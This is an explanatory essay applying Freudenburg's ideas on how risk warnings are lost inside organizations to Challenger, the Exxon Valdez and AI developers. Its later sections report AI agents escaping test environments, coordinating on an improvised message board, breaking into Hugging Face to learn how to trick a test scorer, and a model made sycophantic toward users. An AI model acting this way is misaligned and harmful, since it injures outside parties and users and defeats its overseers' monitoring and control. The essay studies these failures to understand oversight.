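# Freudenburg's bureaucratic attenuation of risk information, and how safety warnings travel inside AI developers

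## What did Freudenburg say happens to warnings as they move up an organization?

Bureaucratic attenuation is the loss or softening of risk information as it moves up an organization. The American sociologist William Freudenburg used the phrase around 1990, while studying how companies and governments run dangerous technologies such as nuclear plants and oil tankers. An engineer who knows about a fault tells a supervisor, who tells a manager, who tells a director, and some of the message is lost at each step. The warning may never reach someone with the power to stop the work, or the fault may sound minor by the time it does.

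The same thing could happen at AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models. Their staff often learn about a danger from an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. They may also learn about it by watching an agent, an AI model that uses software tools to act over many steps. Somebody then has to tell the executives who decide whether to go ahead.

Warnings can fail in several ways, which need different fixes. A warning can get lost on its way up the organization. A danger can fall outside every department's responsibility, so nobody warns about it. Or the people in charge can hear a warning and decide not to act on it. Freudenburg said a good deal about the first two problems but rather little about the third.

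### The 1992 paper

Freudenburg set out the argument in *Nothing Recedes Like Success*, published in 1992 in *RISK: Issues in Health & Safety* (volume 3, number 1). People sometimes place it in *Risk Analysis* instead, an easy mistake because he had presented part of the work at a 1989 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, whose journal that is.

The article draws on other people's research and reports no new data. Freudenburg wrote it for risk assessors, who calculate how likely a plant or a vehicle is to fail. He complained that their calculations took too little account of the organization running the machinery. He limited the claim to technologies that people and institutions manage over years, decades or even centuries, and said it might not apply to other parts of risk assessment, such as extrapolating the effects of chemical doses.

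Freudenburg began with the question of why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes set off enormous public reactions, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) had raised in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought stricter regulation of the whole industry. They proposed that signals about a hazard travel through "stations" (scientists, reporters, public agencies, circles of friends), each of which strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. This process can also weaken public reactions. People worry very little about radon in houses or driving without a seat belt, though both are serious, well-documented hazards.

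Kasperson and colleagues had mostly studied what society does after an accident or an alarming report. Freudenburg asked how the organization in charge makes the accident more likely in the first place. His answer, the organizational amplification of risk, is that organizations unintentionally raise the real probability of accidents through the way they function. *Attenuation* of information leads to *amplification* of risk because people manage a system less carefully when the estimates make it look safe, as Freudenburg explained in *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks* (1991), a report on nuclear waste transport for the state of Nevada.

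He sorted the causes into four sets:

1. Individual human factors. Some people are incompetent or badly trained, and even good workers get tired (accidents are likelier in the five hours after midnight than in the five before). Outsiders count too, from saboteurs to legislators who break an earlier promise to pay for a clean-up.
2. Organizational factors. Most of what he says about warnings is here: differing commitment to safety, bureaucratic attenuation, the splitting of responsibility, and loyal employees who take risks that nobody ordered.
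3. The atrophy of vigilance, meaning the gradual decline of attention and resources for safety during a period without accidents.
4. Unequal resources outside the organization. An oil company can pay scientists to find every error that makes its risk look too high. A citizens' group that lives on bake sales can rarely pay anyone to look for errors in the other direction.

### What a chain of links does to a message

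A link is one step in passing information from one person or level to the next. Freudenburg's basic point is that communication is imperfect, so more links mean more information is lost, as when people whisper a secret around a room and it comes back unrecognizable.

He illustrated this with a calculation in his 1988 *Science* article, *Perceived risk, real risk*, and repeated it in 1991 and 1992. If the correlation between what a person knows about an issue and what that person's supervisor knows is 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, then the correlation falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 over two links. Over seven links it is 0.7⁷ = 0.082, which is close to zero.

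Freudenburg chose the figure of 0.7 per link as an illustration and did not measure it. In 1992 he called it a "relatively generous" assumption, so presumably he thought real organizations did worse, but he gave no data for that either. The result depends heavily on this figure. At 0.9 per link, seven links leave 0.48, about as much as two links leave at 0.7.

Multiplying the correlations also requires assumptions that he did not spell out. Every link must have the same correlation, *r*, and each level must hear only from the level directly below, with no shared documents in which a director could look up what the specialist wrote. Under those conditions, the correlation over *n* links is *r*ⁿ.

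Without that condition, *r* barely constrains the correlation between specialist and director. If both neighboring correlations are 0.7, it can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1 (the range is *r*² ± (1 − *r*²)). It could be near the upper end if the director reads the specialist's report in full and the supervisor between them skims it. The calculation therefore fits an organization where information travels only through the chain of command. It fits less well at a company with shared files and group chats, although the files help only if somebody senior opens them.

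### Why bad news does worse

Random loss of information would leave executives ignorant but wouldn't make them optimistic, because noise can exaggerate a danger as easily as it can hide one. Freudenburg recognized this, and in the 1991 report he also thought, for several reasons, that bad news gets through less well than other information.

People committed to a goal do not like hearing about obstacles to it. Supervisors say they want solutions, not problems, but the solution to a safety problem is often something the organization would rather not do. Freudenburg's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after launch in January 1986. Technicians worried that the O-ring seals in its booster rockets would fail in the cold. They could suggest waiting for warmer weather, which would put NASA further behind schedule, or a redesign, which would take even longer and cost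 a lot of money.

Most warnings are also about accidents that might not happen. If an accident has a 30% chance of happening, an engineer who warns about it will look like an alarmist seven times out of ten, and will annoy the boss whether or not it happens. Freudenburg expected this to produce "a systematic filtering of bad news".

Some invented numbers (they are this reference's own and not Freudenburg's) show how filtering differs from plain loss. Ten pieces of good news and ten pieces of bad news start at the bottom of a company. Good news passes each link with probability 0.95 and bad news with probability 0.7. (This 0.7 is a chance of getting through, and has nothing to do with the correlation above.)

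| | Good news left | Bad news left | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After three links | 8.6 | 3.4 | 29% |
| After seven links | 7.0 | 0.8 | 11% |

Suppose instead that every report, good or bad, has a 0.8 chance of being passed on at each link. After three links, about five of each kind are left. The director knows less than the staff but sees good and bad reports in the right proportions, and asking for more reports would help. With the filter, more such reports would only repeat the same overly favorable picture. It is also hard to catch anyone misleading the director, since every report that arrives is true.

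Experiments with chains of people support Freudenburg's idea that information is lost as it is passed on, but not that the message becomes more reassuring. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), messages about a risk gradually lost their content as people passed them on, but the sense of danger grew. Experiments on networks, in which people send their neighbors "safe" or "danger" signals before a possible disaster, had mixed results. False reassurances traveled faster than true warnings in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, where groups played several rounds, true warnings spread further than false reassurances from the second round on. The participants in these experiments were equals, with no hierarchy among them. A long chain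 does not seem to make news more reassuring by itself, so if companies do filter out bad news, the hierarchy is the more likely cause.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, cite several studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down negative information when they reported to superiors. Subordinates seemed to do this most when they wanted promotion and did not trust their supervisor, though the findings on this were inconsistent.

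Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about an issue they thought was important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up where they worked. Their most common reason was fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker", and of the harm it would do to their relationships at work. One man said his team generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process.

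The 85% is the share of interviewees who had stayed silent at least once, not the share of concerns that went unspoken. Someone who stayed silent once in four years and spoke up fifty times is among the 34. The sample was also small and consisted of volunteers from part-time MBA classes who knew that the interviews were about speaking up. The study shows that silence is a common experience, but it doesn't provide a number for Freudenburg's calculation.

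An experiment can come closer to measuring how often people stay silent, because the experimenter knows who saw the danger. In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) presented people in a laboratory with an apparent hazard, a walk across a wooden plank that looked too weak. In one of the three studies, with 69 participants, some people who were worried about the hazard kept the worry to themselves. But the researchers had designed the situation to produce some silence and had removed other ways of dealing with the hazard, so the rate of silence would not transfer to a workplace. Participants' reports about speaking up also did not match what the researchers observed, which is a reason for caution about interviews too.

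In real air accidents, by contrast, crew members had voiced concern about a hazard in all but two of the 172 cases examined by Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*. The study coded more than 14,000 turns of conversation in cockpit transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018. In 33 accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns. Crews listened less to junior members than to captains. On one cargo flight, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light near the runway, and the plane stalled and crashed.

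The transcripts all come from accidents, so they leave out every flight that a warning saved and cannot show how well speaking up works in general. They do suggest a limit to Freudenburg's filter. A pilot's own life is at stake, the danger is minutes away, and the captain is in the next seat. An office worker with doubts about a product due out in the spring has far more reason to keep quiet, and the warning must pass through several more people.

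### Dangers that nobody owns

Sometimes an organization splits duties among its units in a way that leaves no unit responsible for a danger, so a warning about it may never be raised. Freudenburg called this splitting of duties "diffraction of responsibility." His example was Air New Zealand flight 901, a sightseeing flight that crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing all 257 people on board.

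The pilots had been briefed on a route down the middle of McMurdo Sound, over flat ice. The airline's navigation section then changed the destination coordinates in the aircraft's computer to correct a supposed error, and the new route led straight at the mountain. Under the cloud, the slope ahead looked the same as the white ice the crew expected to see. Freudenburg quotes the sociologist William Catton on why nobody caught the mistake. The person who corrected the coordinates was not responsible for telling the pilot, nor was the programmer responsible for comparing the computer's coordinates with the pilot's chart, nor the controller in Antarctica for asking whether the two agreed.

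Catton concluded that it was "nobody's fault", which goes further than the official inquiry he relied on. Peter Mahon, the judge who led the inquiry, put the main blame on the airline officials who had changed the route without telling the crew. The example still works, because the crew could end up without the information even if nobody hid or softened it. But a manager could have closed the gap between departments, and it is convenient for the departments to blame that gap.

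Freudenburg thought such gaps arise in two ways. In a very complex system, managers cannot assign responsibility for a part that nobody yet knows is crucial. Large organizations are also complex, so problems get missed between units even when somebody could have foreseen them. A retired supervising engineer told him about a plant where the teams were lucky if they understood their own sections, and "nobody but God Almighty" knew how the whole thing fitted together. Better reporting up the chain would not have helped much there, because no one person knew the whole problem.

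Loyal subordinates can also keep a warning from being raised. Freudenburg borrowed the sociologist Carol Heimer's idea that workers take dangerous shortcuts mainly to avoid losing their jobs, and seldom for better pay. Nobody needs to order the shortcuts, because staff work out what their superiors want. A very loyal subordinate may even see the value of leaving the boss uninformed. Freudenburg's example was John Poindexter, a Reagan administration official, and "plausible deniability", a superior's ability to say later that he never knew.

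### Challenger as a test

Challenger was Freudenburg's main case of attenuation. People with technical knowledge had objected to launching in the cold, sometimes forcefully, but those at the top later said they had never heard the objections. Freudenburg thought ordinary loss and filtering of information could explain at least part of this without a cover-up, though he did not rule out irresponsibility. His evidence for what those at the top knew came partly from their own statements, and his remarks on deniability give some reason to treat those statements with caution.

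The presidential commission under William Rogers, which investigated the Challenger accident in 1986, largely supports Freudenburg's account of the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it although their engineers still objected. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the continuing objections, and thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had.

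The Challenger warning crossed the first links in full, including the charts, and then stopped at Marshall. This is attenuation, but it does not look much like multiplying 0.7 by itself, where the same share is lost at each link. People did speak up, although Noort and colleagues list Challenger among the disasters in which people failed to.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which focused more on the years before that night. Since 1981, boosters had been coming back with O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. Each time, engineers and managers analyzed the damage together, found grounds for calling it an acceptable risk, and recorded that conclusion in the official flight reviews. Each safe return made further damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. On her account, the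 engineers who objected in January 1986 were arguing against conclusions that they and their colleagues had been signing for years, and their data looked weak by the standards everyone on the call shared.

If the commission was right, one phone call from a Thiokol engineer to the top launch officials might have saved the crew. On Vaughan's account, better communication would have done little in the earlier years, because a director who read every document would have read that the O-rings were acceptable. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the commission's is mainly about the night before the launch and Vaughan's is mainly about the previous five years. The commission itself said that a briefing at NASA headquarters in August 1985 had described the O-ring damage in enough detail to require action before the next flight, yet the shuttles kept flying.

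Freudenburg's account explains well why the final decision makers were uninformed that night, but it explains much less about how people who knew all about the damage came to accept it. Filtering only partly explains even what happened that night. The Marshall managers heard the warning, thought the engineers had not made their case, and considered the matter closed once Thiokol had withdrawn its advice. They no longer saw a problem to report, so they did not pass the warning on to the officials above them.

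## Why does attention to safety decline when nothing goes wrong?

After a run of safe years, people stop watching for any kind of trouble, and managers stop paying them to watch. This atrophy of vigilance is broader than getting used to one known fault, as NASA did with the O-rings. Freudenburg expected it even in organizations that care more than most about safety and try not to push workers into cutting corners, and he gave three reasons.

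The first reason is complacency and boredom. After the Titanic sank, crews presumably kept a sharp lookout on their next trips through the ice, but fear fades over the years. Automation can make this worse. Engineers often respond to inattention by installing equipment that runs itself, which leaves the operator with the dull job of watching a machine that nearly always works.

The second reason is cost. Safety is hardly any organization's main purpose. An oil company produces oil "while" protecting the environment, as Freudenburg put it, and when money is tight its managers protect production. Safety work is also easy to cut because when a precaution prevents a disaster, nobody knows there would have been one. A near miss can remind managers of the danger, but they can also take it as proof that the existing precautions work.

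The third reason is that routine displaces goals. A department set up to prevent accidents gradually focuses more on its own budget and equipment. Its managers count what is easy to count, such as the number of regulations issued, and pay less attention to whether the plants are safer. This decline is hard to spot because spending and staffing may not fall.

Freudenburg drew the result as a diagram of vigilance over time. Vigilance jumps after one accident and then decays until the next, because organizations keep cutting back until an accident shows that they have cut too much. The diagram illustrates his argument and contains no data. It doesn't specify how fast vigilance decays, so the second accident could come after two quiet years or twenty.

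### The Exxon Valdez

Just after midnight on March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The reef was on the charts and had a flashing red light, and the ship was miles off course. The captain had gone to his quarters and left the third mate in control. The Coast Guard staff on duty were not watching their radar.

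More than 8,000 tankers had gone in and out of the port over the previous decade or so without a catastrophe. Freudenburg thought this success might have helped cause the accident by making everyone relax. The record was less reassuring than it looked, because even if the risk of a catastrophe had been 1 in 8,000 per passage, there would still have been a 37% chance of 8,000 safe passages in a row.

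Precautions shrank during those years, according to a 1989 newspaper investigation that Freudenburg quotes. In 1978 the Coast Guard reduced how far local pilots had to guide departing tankers. In 1982 Alyeska, the oil-company consortium that runs the pipeline and its terminal, disbanded its emergency response team. Starting in 1984, the Coast Guard cut its radar staff at Valdez from 60 to 36 and reduced the radar's power. After oil prices crashed in 1986, state budget cuts put Alaska's environmental agency on a four-day week.

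Atrophy does not explain everything on the newspaper's list. A 1976 state study forecast tanker accidents and called for double hulls and for tugs to escort tankers beyond Bligh Reef. The Coast Guard and Alyeska rejected it, and years of safe passages cannot have made them complacent, because tanker traffic only began in 1977. The study was an overruled warning, meaning one that reached people who had the power to act and decided not to.

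*Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989), which drew on interviews in Alaska that summer, found that the plans for cleaning up a spill had been poor from the start. Alyeska's plan included a spill of 200,000 barrels only because state regulators insisted on it. The Exxon Valdez lost about 260,000. The two pages on this scenario assumed calm seas, light winds and perfect coordination between agencies, and expected crews to recover half the oil at sea. On the day of the accident, 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant were on hand, but an effective response needed nearly 500,000. The regulators had still approved the plan. Since the plans were never good, they don't show that vigilance declined, and the case for atrophy rests mainly on evidence about the radar staff, the pilots and the response team.

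### What atrophy does to warnings

Atrophy makes bureaucratic attenuation worse at both ends of the chain. Fewer people look for danger, so fewer warnings are sent up, and managers who have heard nothing alarming for years are slower to believe the warnings that reach them. On the night of the spill, a state official on board the tanker woke Alyeska's president with a phone call and told him that the spill was "a bad one". Clarke reports that the president allegedly found this too hard to believe and went back to sleep, even though the message had come to him directly and nobody had softened it. Alyeska's barge then reached the ship ten hours late, because workers had unloaded its floating barriers and had to reload them.

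Attenuation probably contributes to atrophy as well. If supervisors filter out near misses, directors hear about fewer problems than the staff see, and have less reason to hesitate before the next cut to safety.

In *Freudenburg Beyond Borders*, Susan Maret (2013) applied the idea of the atrophy of vigilance to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Drawing on congressional inquiries, the 9/11 Commission and insiders' accounts, she suggested that it helps to describe how American institutions failed in their duties. She paired it with two other ideas from Freudenburg and his colleagues: recreancy (the failure of institutions to do what society trusts them to do) and bureaucratic slippage (the way a policy changes as officials reinterpret it at each lower level).

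Maret offered these as tools for thinking about the disaster, not as proof that vigilance had declined. The case also fits the diagram awkwardly, because the years before 2001 were not quiet. Al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a Navy destroyer in 2000. If vigilance inside the United States was low, it may be because officials did not treat attacks abroad as the kind of accident that should raise it.

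### Is the decline avoidable?

Some organizations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents, and researchers who study these "high-reliability organizations" think the decline in attention is avoidable. Their best-known example is the aircraft carrier, which Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described in 1987. Carrier crews train constantly, partly because so many of their members are new, and even a junior sailor is allowed to halt flight operations. Freudenburg concluded from this research that most people do better when their work forces them to stay attentive, even if that means considerable tension.

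That addresses boredom more than cost-cutting, and it depends on the kind of work. Planes land on a carrier every few minutes and small mistakes show up at once, so the crew doesn't have to stay alert for something that happens once a decade. A tanker port would need frequent, realistic drills to create that experience. The drills held in Alaska before the spill went so badly that some were close to disasters themselves, and the organizations still did not act on the results.

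The political scientist Scott Sagan was more pessimistic than the reliability researchers. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a series of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, whose operators had the discipline and money that those researchers recommend. The aircraft carriers the researchers studied show that attention to safety doesn't inevitably decline, though Freudenburg had only called decline the normal pattern.

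### Testing time and safety staff at AI developers

If vigilance is atrophying at AI developers, we would expect them to spend less time and assign fewer people to safety as uneventful releases accumulate. The best-known evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. One tester said the work had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

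OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. This is plausible, and the company could run as many tests in fewer days. But automation doesn't help much with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The newspaper linked the hurry to competition, so its report fits Freudenburg's point about cost pressure better than his point about boredom.

Evidence on safety staffing is patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) were still there. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. In 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, said about 200 people worked on safety, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work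 on safety at OpenAI*. His count included several teams, among them those that build guardrails and write rules for model behavior. The two counts cover different groups, so they can't show whether the total rose or fell, and neither gives safety staff as a share of a fast-growing company.

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up teams with a safety or mission role. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company broke up that team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams. Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research of two groups OpenAI had dissolved earlier.

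OpenAI has disputed a report that it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI reportedly called this "streamlining" before selling shares to the public. The company then said that the team still existed, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

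Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes this division of the work and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget went further in OpenAI's favor. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), it apologized for the first version of its article and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team.

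Nobody seems to have lost a job, so the change is weak evidence of atrophy. Its timing also fits Freudenburg's diagram poorly. It came only weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, when the diagram would predict a sharp rise in vigilance. The greater risk may be diffraction of responsibility, as at Air New Zealand. A model that used hacking skills to improve itself would concern at least two of Jain's research leaders, and she would have to make sure that one of them dealt with it.

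### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's other actions that summer look much more like a jump. It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also described stronger isolation of test environments and broader monitoring. The company had not previously monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It estimated that the new monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a lot to devote to something peripheral.

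Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic, a rival developer, also paused some of its training after its agents hacked outside organizations. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

OpenAI paused training again in September. On September 20, an agent in a restricted training environment got through a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot outside. By the company's account in 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds in its headline that the "kill switch" failed. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional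 safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

During this pause the company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause. One was an accident, and the other was preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, also said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. In Freudenburg's account, organizations wait for an accident to prove that they cut too much from safety. A developer that stops because a test result looks dangerous is doing better than that. But the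 accident and the test result came within weeks of each other, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the test result alone would have been enough to cause the pause.

It is also doubtful that vigilance had been falling before the summer. Gaps in monitoring may have existed from the beginning and mattered more as the models became better at hacking. Freudenburg's tankers were about as dangerous in 1989 as in 1977, so safety declined only if people became less careful, whereas an AI developer can keep the same precautions and still become less safe as its models become more capable. The slow decay in the second half of his diagram is untested here, because it needs a long period without incidents and OpenAI has not had one since.

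### Completing every safety process

Counting staff and testing days would miss the third kind of atrophy, in which the routine continues but protects less and less. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that an AI developer can complete every safety process in full and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through those processes.

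One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had gradually given flight-control software more power over the plane and let it depend on a single sensor. An assessment found each change acceptable, so nobody had to skip a step to make it.

Barkett and colleagues see similar conditions at AI developers. When a model passes its evaluations and nothing bad happens after release, the company counts this in favor of both the model and the evaluations, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model. Testers may record a problem but have no authority to delay the release. The developers also write, carry out and enforce most of the rules that are supposed to restrain them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* more recently proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run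 continues. The same worry applies to this proposal, because a team under pressure can fill in the documents without examining the risks carefully.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this is an argument from analogy. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and all three ended in disaster. Such cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident, since companies that drifted without having one left no such record. They also concede that AI developers talk far more about their own risks than NASA or Boeing did. They write that "consistency is not proof" of drift at AI developers, because departures of safety staff and rewritten safety policies would also fit companies that are learning as they go.

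A company that is learning would be expected to change its policies when it gets new information about safety, and one that is drifting to loosen them when competitors make a move. OpenAI's record is mixed by this standard. It shortened testing during a race in 2025 and tightened controls after the events of July and August 2026. Freudenburg expected every organization to improve right after an accident, so the tighter controls would not have reassured him much. The changes a developer makes after a year or two in which nothing has gone wrong will be better evidence of whether it is learning.

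## What happened to safety warnings inside AI companies?

A warning about an AI model can fail in four ways:

1. Nobody voices it, because the people who see the danger keep quiet.
2. It gets lost on the way, or reaches the people in charge in a milder form.
3. Nobody owns it, because the danger falls between teams.
4. The people in charge hear it and overrule it.

Strictly, bureaucratic attenuation covers only warnings that get lost on the way. Telling the four apart requires knowing which employees saw a danger, whom they told and what those people decided. Companies seldom publish this information, but much more of it came out about OpenAI in 2026, partly because its models attacked another company. Freudenburg died in 2010, so applying his ideas to these cases is this report's own interpretation.

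### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was not supposed to have open internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that reviewed the incident, concluded that the agents did this mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the two groups counted about 1,200 agents on a message board the agents had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

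People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No response on record |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
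| July 4–6 | The agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and responders found signs of a takeover | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the gaps they knew of |
| July 7 | Nothing new | OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations |
| July 8–13 | Nobody noticed the agents getting back online and breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to check on its own data |
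| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to the agents | OpenAI began stopping the runs and realized that its agents were probably the attackers |

OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. Yet an internal team had seen agents using it in May, and the on-call staff had identified it in June. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day as the technical report, OpenAI partly blamed "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". It also conceded in the post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report uses the much milder "could have".

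It is hard to tell whether the information failed to move up or sideways. OpenAI has not named the team that saw the agents in May. If it was a research team, its members may not have reported to the security leaders who took charge on July 5, and someone would have had to pass the information from one group to the other. OpenAI's planned changes suggest that passing information between teams was at least part of the problem. The company wrote that the agents' behavior did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it promised to specify which teams must respond and who may stop a run. Some staff therefore probably did not know this in May, which would be an example of diffraction of responsibility.

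The June alert looks more like attenuation. The on-call staff presumably belonged to the same security operation as the leaders of July 5, and they had already connected the alert to the message board. Eight days later, their own leaders did not know about it. But the on-call staff had also judged that the run could continue, so they thought they had dealt with the warning and had little reason to report it upward. NASA's managers at Marshall did much the same after Thiokol withdrew its advice. Overruling a warning low in the hierarchy can keep information from people higher up.

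OpenAI has not explained why the staff thought the run could continue. ExploitGym requires agents to hack, so the staff may understandably have taken some signs of hacking to mean that the test was working as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. METR and Redwood Research cannot supply that reasoning, because OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, as Forlini reported. That period starts on the day the evaluations resumed, after all the missed warnings. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the sightings in May and June.

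Knowing about the message board on July 5 would have helped the leaders prevent the attack only if it had changed their decision to restart the evaluations. They unintentionally wiped the board anyway when they rebuilt the service, and the agents had a new one running by July 8. Knowing about it might have changed the decision, because hundreds of agents helping each other get around restrictions is a bigger problem than a fault in one piece of software.

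Acting in May could have done more good because the model that led the attack was in training while the first message board existed. OpenAI found that agents increasingly tampered with their environment during one of the model's training runs, and that training then reinforced this behavior. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. If so, the model became more dangerous the longer OpenAI delayed.

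### The emails to executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives about a broader worry that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages and described them on September 29, 2026, in an article that also ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

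The executives answered the employees' warning and overruled it, so "ignored", the word in the headline, is not quite right. Attenuation cannot explain why nothing changed, because the employees had written directly to people who could act.

The employees' warning was apparently also a good one. By the time of the attack, OpenAI had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the full emails are not public, so the employees may have meant other tests.

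Hindsight may make the executives look worse than they did at the time. Top managers at a company this size presumably get many warnings, and reporters have more reason to report the ones that came true. Still, the answer the newspaper describes was about the schedule, which fits Freudenburg's account of companies protecting production. An executive who thinks a warning is mistaken would normally say why the danger is small, and nothing in the published exchange suggests that anyone did.

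The newspaper also spoke to independent security researchers who had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. The researchers said the company at first disregarded them. According to the AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

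The executives' decision probably made it easier for later warnings to get lost. Without monitors reading the agents' reasoning, OpenAI depended more on cruder security alerts and on somebody happening to see what the agents were doing, recognizing the danger, and telling the right colleague.

### The sycophancy release

OpenAI had overruled a much vaguer warning in April 2025, before releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of the decision to release it.

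Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. With only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold back the update, OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user trials "overrule those vibe checks", the company's informal name for hands-on testing.

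The decision was not easy, because none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A manager who received their comments in full would have learned that something might be wrong, but not what. Like the engineers at Thiokol, the testers could not back up their worry with the kind of data their colleagues trusted.

Part of the reason is that nobody was clearly responsible for dealing with the danger. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance. But this research was not yet part of the release process, which included no test for sycophancy. With such a test, somebody could have checked the testers' impression and perhaps quantified it.

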